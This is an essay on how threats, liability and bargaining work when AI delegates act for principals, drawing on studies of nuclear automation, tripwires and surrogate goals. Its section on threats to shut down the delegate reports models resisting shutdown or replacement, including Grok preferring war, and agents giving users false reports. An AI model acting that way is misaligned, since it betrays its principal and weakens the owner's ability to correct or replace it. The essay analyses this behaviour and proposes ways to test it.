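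If the bakery has to compensate the mill, its owner will spend 4 on software that checks the orders. The penalty then deters careless promises even though the delegate owns nothing. In experiments, principals were treated leniently when they acted through someone else, but a court that orders the full 100 grants no such leniency.

This kind of deterrence works mainly while the owner is choosing and setting up the delegate. Suppose the mill threatens to sue during a negotiation the owner isn't watching. The threat changes the outcome only if she has already set up the delegate to count legal costs or to call her when someone mentions a lawsuit. A human broker with savings might worry about the lawsuit without that preparation.

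### When the owner can't foresee or control the act

Now suppose the owner knows that the delegate has a 10 per cent chance of making a false promise, but has no check that would reduce it. If she is strictly liable, meaning that she pays even if she was not careless, using the delegate costs her an expected 10. She will stop using it if it saves her only 6 compared with a human broker who makes no such mistakes, and keep using it if it saves her 15. Liability therefore still affects whether she uses the delegate, even though it can't make the delegate more careful.

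Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if she failed to take reasonable care. If the court finds that she took reasonable care, the mill bears the loss, so the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on her or the delegate. She will keep using the delegate even if it saves her only 6.

Strict liability also fails if the owner underestimates the risk. If she thinks the chance of a false promise is 1 per cent, and that the check would cut it to 0.2 per cent, she expects the check to save her only 0.8 and won't pay 4 for it. She may learn from the first lawsuit, but a program can make the same mistake in dozens of negotiations before anyone complains. This is a practical reason for Kolt's concern about speed and scale.

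The developer may be in a better position to prevent the mistake. Suppose 1,000 firms use the same delegate, and false promises cost each firm an expected 10 a year. The developer could remove four-fifths of those losses with a change costing 500. No single customer would pay 500 to save itself 8, but the change saves 8,000 across all 1,000, so a developer who had to pay the damages would make the change. The developer also sees failures across many customers, unlike the bakery, which sees only its own.

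Developer liability has the same weakness as broker liability if the developer has few assets. A principal could also run its delegate through a subsidiary that owns almost nothing. Requiring insurance would help in both cases, as long as the insurer can judge the risk and charges more for careless designs. If every firm pays the same premium, the mill gets its compensation but the firms have little reason to improve their delegates.

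Software design can sometimes prevent the act without penalties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* recommends treating AI agents as software instead of managing them through incentives, partly by using APIs, the interfaces through which programs send requests to each other. The ordering system could reject any purchase larger than the bakery's ovens can use. That would prevent the false promise even if the delegate ignored every possible loss, but only if someone had thought of the mistake in advance.

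A threat of legal action also has to reach the right party. Riedl and Desai describe a shopping agent that finds an item at $425 but pays $450 for it elsewhere because the company that runs the agent has a deal with the more expensive seller. Such a delegate partly serves the company, so a threat to harm the user may have less effect on it than a threat to end the deal. They also point out that agency law expects third parties to know whom an agent represents. If the mill doesn't know that a buying program belongs to the bakery, it can't tell whom to sue or what the program's principal stands to lose.

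### Threats to shut down the delegate

A counterpart might try threatening the AI system directly, as some users do in the hope of getting better answers. Meincke and colleagues (2025) tested threats and promises of tips on difficult multiple-choice questions and found that they generally had no significant effect on accuracy. The effect on individual questions could be large, but accuracy rose on some and fell on others.

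This doesn't show that models ignore threats in a negotiation. A threat won't help a model answer a physics question it can't work out, but the model could always agree to a surcharge. A test of whether threats work in bargaining would therefore have to measure concessions.

In some laboratory tests, models have acted to avoid shutdown or replacement. Fitoussi reports that, in his informal test, Grok preferred dragging its country into war over being shut down. Such behaviour challenges the premise that an AI delegate has no stake, because a delegate that gives up other things to keep running treats shutdown as a loss.

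Such a stake could make it a worse delegate. Suppose the mill demands its surcharge of 8, and there is a 30 per cent chance that it will stop the ovens if the bakery refuses. The bakery's expected loss from refusing is 6, so a faithful delegate refuses. The mill's director then adds that he will persuade the owner to replace the system. If the delegate treats being replaced as equivalent to a loss of 5 to the bakery, and thinks the director has an even chance of succeeding, it adds 2.5 to the expected loss. The total is now 8.5, so it pays the 8, even though replacing it would cost the bakery nothing.

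The owner might try to use the same concern by warning the delegate that she will replace it if it makes a bad deal. Human employees often work under such a threat. But the warning could also give the delegate a reason to hide a bad deal from her. Some of the agents in the user-presence study gave their users false reports even without such a threat.

A model may avoid shutdown without valuing its own survival. A program whose only goal is to get the bakery a good contract has a reason to keep running, because it can't finish negotiating once it has shut down. Shutdown then matters to it only because the bakery would lose out, and the owner could remove that reason by telling it that another system will finish the job equally well. The model might also be imitating the many stories in which machines resist their makers, in which case its behaviour could change with the wording of the prompt.

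Researchers could separate these explanations by varying what happens to the task after the shutdown. In one version, nobody finishes it. In another, an equally capable replacement with the same goals takes over, and the prompt describes the replacement in several ways. A model that resists only when the task would go unfinished is protecting its principal's interests as it understands them. If it resists in both versions, however the replacement is described, it is acting as though it has a stake of its own, and a counterpart may be able to threaten it without threatening its principal.

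## Is a threat more credible when a machine will carry it out?

A delegate with nothing to lose can make threats as well as receive them. The mill doubts the owner's threat to sue over the reserved flour because the lawsuit would cost her more than she would recover. A program that ignores legal fees, or follows a fixed rule to sue, removes that doubt as long as the owner can't stop the program.

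*Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) applies the argument to nuclear weapons. A nuclear attack on a state that can strike back invites the attacker's own destruction, so threats to launch one are hard to believe, especially when made to protect an ally. Charles de Gaulle asked whether the United States would "trade New York for Paris". A computer programmed to carry out the threat would do so even if New York would be destroyed in return, unless its programmers had also told it to weigh that loss.

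A leader still has to switch the machine on. Suppose the leader gains 12 if the target complies and loses 1,000 in a war. The leader can back down from an ordinary threat if the target refuses, but once an irrevocable machine is on, refusal means war. Switching it on therefore makes sense only if the chance of refusal is below about 1.2 per cent. The leader has to decide whether to risk war before the target responds, and the target may doubt that the leader has switched the machine on.

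### Leaving something to chance

Schelling proposed a less absolute solution, the "threat that leaves something to chance". A state that would never choose war can still threaten its opponent by taking steps that raise the risk of an unintended one. His example was two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill them both, and the other may give in to avoid the accident.

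Suppose each side would lose 1,000 in a war, while the target would lose 8 by backing down and the threatener 12. Neither would start a war over such small amounts. But a 1 per cent risk of war is an expected loss of 10 for each side. That is more than the target would lose by backing down but less than the threatener would, so only the target would back down. At half a per cent the target would stand firm, and at 2 per cent the threatener would give up. The threat works only if the risk is between 0.8 and 1.2 per cent, and a leader has to guess where that narrow range lies.

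States have raised this kind of risk by putting nuclear forces on hair-trigger alert or by giving lower-level commanders authority to launch, as US presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan did in various circumstances. Even then, a person has to decide to fire unless the equipment fails.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", automated part of the decision to retaliate. Once someone turned it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and could not reach the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. In most accounts, it would also have fired communication rockets to send out the launch order, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026). Accounts differ on how the system worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully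 deployed it.

Perimeter therefore left the last step to people. It also addressed a different doubt from the mill's about the lawsuit. Soviet leaders would have had every motive to retaliate after a nuclear attack, but they might have died before giving the order. Perimeter was a way to retaliate without them. The officer in the bunker could still refuse, but with the country under attack and its leaders silent, he would have had less reason to hold back than a leader deciding whether to start a war.

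### A nuclear threat over Estonia

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation could support a much more aggressive threat. They asked British participants to imagine that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. Vladimir Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. The warning came in three versions:

- In the ambiguous version, Putin doesn't mention using nuclear weapons.
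- In the explicit version, he says Russia will launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO crosses the line.
- In the automated version, he makes the same threat but says that an AI system will launch the weapon as soon as Russian sensors detect the missiles or aircraft.

In both nuclear versions, participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order. In the automated version, the agencies had also confirmed that the system was on.

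The researchers registered their predictions in advance and ran three studies. The first, in September 2023, surveyed 800 members of the public, and the second, in February 2024, surveyed about 1,060. Participants in both read the ambiguous version and then one of the other two. The third, in October 2024, surveyed 117 Members of Parliament, who read all three versions. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

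Mentioning nuclear weapons had a clear effect. In the first study, the share of people who thought nuclear use more likely than not rose from 35 per cent after the ambiguous threat to 56 per cent after an explicit one, automated or not. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 per cent. The MPs' answers shifted in the same direction, though by less on most measures. Their average estimate of the chance of nuclear use rose from 34 to about 39 per cent.

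The effect of automation was less consistent. The table compares the automated threat with the explicit threat that Putin himself would carry out.

| | Belief that Russia would carry out the threat | Willingness to back down | Fear of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First public study | 12.3 points higher | Higher (20% strongly opposed crossing the line, against 10.9%) | Over 13 points higher |
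| Second public study | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| MPs | No significant difference (39.1% against 38.5%) | Higher (support for crossing the line about 9 points lower) | No significant difference (28.2% against 26.3%) |

In the second study, automation made the threat more believable without making people significantly more willing to back down. Among the MPs, automation lowered support for crossing the line by 9 points, but estimates of p differed by only about half a point. If a threat works by changing the target's estimate of p, a difference that small can't explain the drop in support. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so wanted to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The study tested neither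 idea.

The MPs' result is also fairly fragile. Automation moved their answers by only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, with a p-value of about 0.04. That p-value appears to come from a one-sided test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

A change of wording between the two public studies may matter more. In the first study, the automated version included a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The second study dropped that sentence because a real system might well have an override, and the effect on the public's willingness to back down was no longer significant. We can't be sure that dropping the sentence caused the change, but an automated threat should be less effective if people think its owner can stop it.

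Explicit threats also had side effects that a threatener wouldn't want. Compared with the ambiguous warning, they made the public see Russia as more dangerous, and made people more willing to increase military spending significantly and less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Russia might therefore get its way in Estonia and then face a better-armed NATO. Automation didn't significantly add to any of these effects, perhaps because the explicit threat had already pushed most people's answers close to the end of the scale.

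The participants were answering a survey, not facing a nuclear threat, and the confirmation from intelligence agencies settled a question that could be open in a real crisis. It's also unclear whether a nuclear state would take the step at all. AI Frontiers cites a 2025 US defence law that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late 2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to launch. France and Britain have made similar commitments. Horowitz expects the choice to depend on how confident a state is that it could still retaliate after a first strike. A state that fears losing its missiles has more reason to accept the dangers of automation.

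### Showing resolve by putting something at risk

Other research suggests that machines could make threats less convincing. A state that doesn't intend to fight can still gain by threatening to, so the target looks for something a bluffer wouldn't do. The state can sink costs, for example by moving an army to the border, which is expensive whether or not there is a war. Or it can tie its hands, such as with a public promise that would embarrass its leader if broken. Machines are cheap to send and nobody mourns them, so sending them may show very little about the state's willingness to fight.

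Sterbenz and Trager (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons and Coercive Threats*, argue that whether a threat is more credible when a machine will carry it out depends on how much harm the target can do in return. In their model, a challenger is willing to fight if the value of the prize, multiplied by the chance of winning, is greater than the cost of war. If the chance of winning is 80 per cent, a challenger who values the prize at 10 is willing to fight when the cost of war is below 8, and one who values it at 20 is willing to fight when the cost is below 16.

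| How the challenger would fight | Cost of war | Net value of war if the prize is worth 10 | Net value of war if the prize is worth 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| With troops, against a weak target | 12 | −4 | 4 |
| With autonomous weapons, against a weak target | 3 | 5 | 13 |
| With autonomous weapons, against a target that can do 10 of damage at home | 13 | −5 | 3 |

If the war would need troops, the target wants to know which challenger it faces. Sending an army to the border at a cost of 11 would show this, since a challenger that values the prize at 10 would not spend 11 to get it. With autonomous weapons and a weak target, both challengers would fight, so neither needs to show which one it is. Against the stronger target, only one would fight, but either could send autonomous weapons to the border at a cost of 1, so their presence would not tell the target which challenger it faces.

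Sterbenz and Trager therefore expect states of similar strength to keep using costly signals, including putting soldiers at risk. They also expect powerful states to start threatening weak ones over smaller matters. In the table, the prize of 10 became worth a war only when the cost of war fell.

Amy Zegart, a political scientist at Stanford, argues that cheap weapons can make a threat more credible. She surveyed 259 foreign military officers between 2015 and 2017 and concluded that costly signals are less convincing than theorists had assumed. An army at the border may show that a state is serious today, but in a long war the target is waiting for the state to tire of fighting. Zegart argues that armed drones let a state fight almost indefinitely, which makes its threat to keep fighting easier to believe. She limits the argument to states with advanced drones facing states without them.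 Her survey also measured what officers find convincing, which may differ from what they would do under attack.

Grieco and Hutto are much less optimistic about drones in counterterrorism. In an abstract quoted in the Atlantic Council's *Grieco in International Politics* (2021), they accept that drones do terrorists serious harm but argue that constant surveillance and low-risk strikes make it harder to issue a clear threat or a believable promise of restraint. A militant who can be struck at any moment, at almost no risk to the other side, has little reason to think that stopping will make him safe.

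The traditional alternative is a tripwire, a force too small to stop an attack but whose soldiers' deaths are supposed to bring their government into the war. Schelling's example was the 7,000 American soldiers in West Berlin, who could not have held off the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and after that the United States could not gracefully back out.

Reiter and Poast (2021), in *The Truth About Tripwires*, doubt that tripwire forces achieve much. Military deaths don't always lead to war. In October 1941, attacks on two American destroyers killed 126 people, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent. The United States eventually withdrew after its peacekeepers died in Beirut in 1983 and in Mogadishu in 1993. Berlin is weaker evidence than it seems. Soviet and East German archives contain no sign of a plan to invade the western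 half of the city, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

Reiter and Poast's main case is Korea. In March 1949, North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there might be 20,000, and Stalin refused. By September, the North's estimate had dropped to between 500 and 2,400. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim had promised a victory within days, and he insisted on speed so that the Americans would have no time to react. The United States did intervene. Stalin had expected the North to win before American willingness to fight could matter, so his mistake was not simply to doubt that willingness. Reiter and Poast don't claim that the troop withdrawal was enough to cause the war, and Stalin also had political reasons for changing his mind, including his wish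 to keep China from leading the communist world.

Musgrave and Ward (2021), in *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments*, found that hypothetical attacks on American troops abroad increased support for escalation only modestly. The increase seemed to come more from a desire for revenge than from concern about the country's reputation. By contrast, *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a doctoral dissertation, predicts that even a small force ties a government's hands, because its loss would provoke nationalist feeling.

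*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game with both crewed and uncrewed forces. The results suggested that crewed forces may deter better, as one would expect from the argument about lives at risk. But players also changed how much autonomy their machines had in order to show resolve, which is closer to throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken. And replacing crewed forces with uncrewed ones didn't necessarily look like a weaker commitment to an ally. RAND calls the work exploratory, and a single game can't show how large any of these effects would be.

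### Certainty and resolve

The case for automation and the case for costly signals don't really contradict each other. Punishment can follow because a machine will deliver it whatever its owner wants, or because the owner wants to deliver it. Let a be the chance that a machine is on, works, and is beyond its owner's control, and let r be the chance that the owner would otherwise choose to punish. The target should then expect punishment with probability

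p = a + (1 − a) × r.

Suppose a costly signal, such as a large army at the border, would raise r from 0.2 to 0.7.

| Chance that the machine will act whatever its owner wants (a) | p without the costly signal | p with the costly signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 85% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

If the machine is certain to act, the owner's resolve makes no difference to the threat's credibility. If the owner can switch it off, credibility depends only on resolve. It is therefore misleading to treat drones and automated launch systems as the same kind of thing. A drone keeps its operator out of danger, but a person usually still decides whether it fires. Drones therefore raise p by making punishment less risky for the owner, which increases r. Soldiers in a tripwire are also supposed to increase r, by making it harder to do nothing.

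An unreliable machine might do a little of both. A state that switches on a system that could fire by mistake accepts a real danger, and a state that cared little about the dispute wouldn't. It is like Schelling's climber moving towards the edge, with a computer fault in place of a loose stone. Members of the public in Schwartz and Horowitz's studies thought automation made an accident more likely, and the researchers note that this fear could help the state making the threat.

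### False alarms

A person who can back down can also notice a mistake. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction and reported it as one, not as an attack. A machine programmed to launch on such a warning would have responded to the false alarm with a strike.

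Errors can also enter long before an alarm. In the same period, a Soviet computer program called VRYAN estimated the risk of an American first strike from selective data that tended to confirm what Soviet officials already feared. The program contributed to a scare later in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

Even a small yearly risk that the machine will launch when there is no attack adds up over time. At 1 per cent a year, the chance of at least one such launch over 30 years is about 26 per cent. Speed also makes a mistake harder to contain. In RAND's game, fast autonomous systems caused escalation that the players hadn't intended. If both sides had machines that ignored losses, losses would not make either machine stop.

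False alarms also weaken the threat. If the machine may punish a target despite its restraint, the target gains less from restraint and has more reason to destroy or hack the machine before it fires.

### Calling off the threat

An irrevocable threat has to stop when the target complies. This is easier with deterrence, since the target complies by not acting. With compellence, the machine has to detect that the target has met the demand.

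Suppose the mill's program will certainly cancel Friday's delivery unless it records the surcharge of 8 by noon. The mill's bank is slow, and the bakery thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that its payment will arrive too late. Paying would reduce the bakery's expected loss from cancellation by only 6, from 20 to 14, so it refuses to pay 8. The threat fails, even though it is credible, because the bakery doubts the accompanying promise that paying will secure the delivery.

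The mill's director could solve this by keeping the power to override the program, but then he could also back down, and the bakery would know it. A better solution would be to connect the program to an account both firms can see, so that it releases the flour as soon as the money arrives.

Concessions between states are rarely so clear. A column of tanks that turns round may be withdrawing or looking for another route, and RAND expects machines to be especially poor at recognising de-escalation.

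### Keeping the machine secret

A machine can deter only those who know about it. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) imagines a naval blockade by uncrewed ships that will attack anything that comes within a set distance. The outcome depends on whether the ships are reliable and whether the defender has convinced the attacker that they are.

| | The attacker is convinced | The attacker is not convinced |
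|---|---|---|
| The ships are reliable | Both sides know what crossing the line will bring | The attacker has to guess |
| The ships are unreliable | The defender is bluffing successfully | Neither side knows what the ships will do |

Sacks thinks the blockade is most stable when the ships are reliable and the attacker knows it. He recommends showing new autonomous weapons in large exercises, partly because a rival may assume that even better ones are still hidden. But armed forces have good reasons for secrecy. An attacker who knows how the ships choose their targets may find a way to fool them.

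A defender's announcement that its ships will fire on their own proves little, since a defender with untested ships would say the same. An exercise can show that the ships are able to do this, but not that they will be in that mode during an attack or that no admiral can call them back.

The Soviet Union never announced its Perimeter system during the Cold War. The system may have reassured Soviet commanders that they could retaliate, but it could hardly have deterred an American president who did not know it existed.

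## Can a delegate's goals be designed so that threats do less harm?

The designers of an AI delegate choose what it counts as a loss, and they can include events that do its principal no harm. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann (2017) proposed giving an agent a surrogate goal, an extra goal meant to draw threats away from anything its principal values. In his example, Alice fears that someone will threaten to kill her unless she pays. She makes herself care as much about stopping anyone from building a platinum sphere 42.82 centimetres wide as about staying alive, in the hope that extortionists will threaten to build the sphere instead.

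People can't easily change what they care about, but programmers can change a delegate's score by adding a line of code. Baumann wonders, though, whether people's outrage at a burned flag works a little like a surrogate goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the original idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016.

### Burning money instead of buying adverts

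*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* gives a more ordinary case, in which a rival threatens to spend $100 on hostile advertising unless a business leaves the local market. Suppose the business is the bakery chain, the market is worth $200 to it, and the adverts would cost it $500 in sales. A faithful delegate gives in if the rival is more than 40 per cent likely to carry out the threat, because the expected loss in sales is then greater than the $200 the market is worth.

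The bakery's engineers now add a surrogate goal. If the delegate refuses a demand and the rival burns $100 of its own money in response, the delegate's score falls by 500, as it would for the adverts. The rival can now threaten to burn the money, and the delegate will again give in if the chance of the rival carrying out the threat is above 40 per cent. Suppose the rival gains $150 if the bakery leaves.

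| What happens | Threat of adverts: rival, bakery | Threat of burning: rival, bakery |
|---|---|---|
| The delegate gives in | +150, −200 | +150, −200 |
| The delegate refuses and the rival backs down | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| The delegate refuses and the rival goes ahead | −100, −500 | −100, 0 |

The rival loses nothing by switching to the new threat, because the new threat costs the same to carry out and is just as likely to work. The bakery still loses the market whenever the delegate gives in. It gains only when the rival carries out the threat, and then it avoids the entire $500 loss.

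The delegate has to treat the two events as about equally bad. If burning lowered its score by only 250, it would give in only above 80 per cent, and the rival would do better with adverts. If burning lowered the score by 1,000, the rival would switch to burning, but the delegate would give in above 20 per cent and lose the market more often. With exactly equal weights, the rival has no reason to prefer burning, so the delegate needs to care slightly more about burning or be slightly less willing to give in to adverts. The second option changes how the delegate responds to adverts, which is a drawback if a rival doesn't understand the surrogate goal and threatens adverts anyway.

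A delegate with a surrogate goal is deliberately unfaithful, because it counts a loss of 500 that its principal doesn't bear. But the owner doesn't gain at the rival's expense, whereas she did gain at the mill's expense when she sent a delegate that ignored idle ovens.

The new goal should also not change the delegate's other decisions. A delegate that wanted to prevent all burning of money might spend the bakery's funds on fire safety at banks. Baumann's sphere avoids this problem because such spheres almost never occur. Alternatively, the goal could count burned money only when someone burns it to carry out a threat, but then the delegate has to distinguish threats from ordinary bargaining, which Baumann expects to be difficult. For example, a mill that will sell its flour elsewhere unless the bakery pays more is usually bargaining, not making a threat.

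A rival might also threaten to run the adverts and burn money together for more pressure. Baumann recommends a surrogate loss that grows without limit, so that a rival who wants a bigger threat can threaten to burn more money instead. He also considers a surrogate that the principal would welcome. The bakery's delegate could be designed to treat a $100 donation to the owner's favourite food bank as a loss, so a rival that carried out its threat would do some good. Baumann thinks this version is particularly brittle.

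### Safe Pareto improvements

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) develops the idea into a general theory. A change to a game is a safe Pareto improvement if every principal is certain to do at least as well as in the original game, however the delegates would have played it. The table for the adverts has this property if the delegate responds the same way to both threats, because nobody does worse in any row.

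The advantage of this approach is that the principals don't have to predict the original outcome. Suppose two principals expect their delegates to play Chicken, and someone suggests tossing a coin to decide who swerves. If each principal is confident of winning, both will reject the coin. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria*, regard predicting which equilibrium players will reach as "an unsolved and probably unsolvable problem". They rely instead on two assumptions about how play in one game relates to play in another:

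- Delegates never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that does worse than some other action whatever the other side does. Removing such an action doesn't change how they play.
- Delegates play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if the actions match up and each side's payoffs in one are its payoffs in the other, multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant.

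In the 2021 paper, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand the desert or hold back, and each can send an army or only its leader. An army beats a leader who comes alone, so sending only the leader is strictly dominated and both countries send armies. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that lowers each country's payoff by 3.

The two governments can instead tell their delegates to leave the armies at home, but to treat two unarmed demands for the desert as though they were worth −3 to each side. The delegates face the same payoffs as before and should make the same demands. But if both demand the desert, the two unarmed leaders are now in a standoff that is actually worth 1 to each country. The other outcomes are worth the same as before.

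Each government must make its instruction conditional on the other's. If only one country left its army at home, the other could invade, gaining 5 while the unarmed country lost 5.

Language models may not play games with the same structure in the same way, though this is a natural assumption for ideal players. Payne found that models took very different risks when he changed the story around the same choice. A model might likewise take greater risks in a dispute over one desert than in the same dispute over another.

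### Improving a game of Chicken

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) works through a version of Chicken in which no one has to change a delegate's goals. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier game, but side 2 has a third option, to concede.

| | Side 2 dares | Side 2 swerves | Side 2 concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side 1 dares | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
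| Side 1 swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

Side 2 gets nothing by conceding and at least 1 by swerving, so it never concedes. But conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, more than any other outcome, and the two sides can choose it if they agree on payments.

They do this through a token game. Each side writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and both reveal their choices together. The words matter only because the sides have already committed to particular moves and payments for each pair of words. They choose these moves and payments so that every original payoff v becomes 0.5v + 2.5.

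| | Side 2 writes "dare" | Side 2 writes "swerve" |
|---|---|---|
| Side 1 writes "dare" | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| Side 1 writes "swerve" | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

If side 1 writes "dare" and side 2 writes "swerve", they actually do so, for payoffs of 8 and 0. Side 1 then pays 3 to side 2, which leaves them with 5 and 3. In the two cases where side 1 writes "swerve", side 2 again swerves and side 1 pays it either 5 or 4. If both write "dare", they hold a lottery with a five-in-twelve chance of a real crash, and otherwise both swerve. The lottery is worth −2 to each side on average.

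The winner's payoff of 5 is unchanged, and every other payoff is higher. The new game has the same structure, so the sides should write "dare" as often as they would have dared in the original game, which is one time in six in the mixed equilibrium. Each side's expected payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and the chance of a real crash falls from 2.8 to about 1.2 per cent.

The two sides can't simply agree to swerve whenever both write "dare". Writing "dare" would then always be the better choice, so both would write it and each would get 3. A side that had expected to win 5 would reject that agreement. The remaining risk of a crash still gives each side a reason to swerve.

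Token games are also easier to enforce than changes to a delegate's goals. Sauerberg and Oesterheld point out in *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) that a counterpart would need detailed knowledge of how a delegate makes decisions to know which goals it was pursuing. With a token game, the counterpart only has to check afterwards that each side did what the tokens required, and a side that didn't could face a court penalty or a damaged reputation.

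### How often do such improvements exist?

Sauerberg and Oesterheld searched for safe Pareto improvements in 350,000 random two-player games, with between three and nine actions for each player.

| What the players can commit to | Games with a safe Pareto improvement |
|---|---|
| Changing their delegates' goals | 6.4% |
| One fixed outcome, whatever would have happened | 7.5% |
| A token game | 9.0% |
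| A token game, with the option of destroying some of their own gains | 10.6% |
| Changing their delegates' goals, with payments | 12.1% |
| A token game with payments | 46.3% |

Payments make a large difference, but the 46.3 per cent includes games in which only one side can gain. These are 33 per cent of all games, leaving about 13 per cent in which both sides can gain. In most of those, the two sides prefer different improvements, so they have something new to bargain over.

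Real disputes don't have random payoffs, so the figures are better for comparing methods than for predicting how often the methods would help. In ordinary Chicken, without the option to concede, for example, the three outcomes without a crash all have a total payoff of 6, so payments between the players can't improve on any of them without making someone worse off.

For such cases, Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest bringing in an outside investor. The two sides agree never to actually crash. If both write "dare", they swerve, receive 3 each, and each pay 12 to the investor, which leaves each with the usual −9. In the mixed equilibrium, both write "dare" once in 36 games, so the right to receive the 24 is worth about 0.67. If the investor pays that much in advance, each side gains 0.33. The investor must be unable to influence the game, since it profits when both sides write "dare".

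### A test on language models

*Implementing surrogate goals* tested whether a language model can treat a harmless threat like a harmful one. The researchers used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn as much money as the rumours would have cost the restaurant. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 on pineapple pizzas.

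The model could only give in or refuse. The researchers collected 20 answers to each version to estimate how often it gave in, and compared three main methods:

- Prompting: the instructions explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning: the researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In the most successful version, they took the model's own answers to ordinary threats and trained it to give the same answers to threats of burning.
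- Detect, translate, respond: the model first checked whether someone was threatening to burn their own money. If so, it rewrote the scenario with the ordinary threat. A fresh session, with no mention of surrogate goals, then answered the rewritten version.

They measured how closely two probabilities of giving in matched by averaging the squared difference between them. On this scale, 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 percentage points. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn without anyone threatening to burn it, for example in a bush fire, to see whether the new goal affected other decisions.

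| Method | How well responses to burning matched responses to ordinary threats | Change in decisions when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Much worse than the other two | Just over 5 points if the model reasoned first, over 10 if it didn't |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Detect, translate, respond | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method also left responses to ordinary threats essentially unchanged, and had little or no effect on tests of general ability. Prompting lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on some of those tests, apparently because the model refused more questions. The researchers favour the three-step method because it has smaller side effects, though it worked badly with GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results.

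A serious worry about surrogate goals is that a delegate that knows burning is harmless to its principal may see no reason to give in, and the rival will then go back to adverts. The three-step method also addresses this worry, because the session that decides never learns that the original threat was harmless. This protection depends on the translation, which was easy here because every surrogate threat had an obvious equivalent. Translation would be harder if the bakery could respond to hostile adverts with adverts of its own, because there is no obvious equivalent response to a fire.

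The paper appeared in April 2026, but the models it tested date from 2023 and early 2024. A current model might follow the simple prompt much better, or might be quicker to reason that the fire doesn't matter. The Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda on safe Pareto improvements reports, from informal experience, that current models mostly reason poorly about the subject even when given plenty of explanation.

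The experiment also had no real threatener, so it tested whether the delegate would respond correctly to a threat of burning, but not whether anyone would choose to make that threat.

### Will a rival switch to the harmless threat?

If the rival thinks the surrogate goal is a bluff, it will threaten adverts, and the delegate will respond as it would have without the new goal. The bakery is then no worse off, as Baumann points out, but it gains nothing from the surrogate goal.

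One difficulty is that people judge what someone cares about from what they do. Baumann argues in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that this conflicts with the requirement that the new goal leave other decisions alone. The bakery's delegate works every day to protect sales and never acts to stop money from being burned, so a rival has good evidence for the first goal and none for the second. The delegate could spend a little on preventing fires to be more convincing, but that would waste the bakery's money. Showing the rival the delegate's code would be better, if the rival can confirm that the delegate is running it.

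Even a rival that believes the bakery has the surrogate goal may prefer adverts for reasons the bakery doesn't know. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that alone knows the downsides of carrying out each threat, including damage to its reputation and the reactions of third parties.

Suppose the rival carries out every threat that the delegate refuses, and the delegate gives in half the time. Threatening to burn $100 earns the rival $25 on average, which is half of the $150 it gains when the delegate gives in, minus half of the $100 it burns when the delegate refuses. The adverts would also bring the rival $40 worth of new customers, so they cost it only $60. Threatening to run them earns it $45 on average, so it will choose the adverts.

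The owner could make burning more attractive to the rival by having the delegate respond to a threat to burn only $50 as it does to the adverts. Threatening to burn $50 earns the rival 50, so the rival switches to that threat. Before the change, half the threats cost the bakery 200 and half cost it 500, an average loss of 350 per threat. After it, the average loss is 100.

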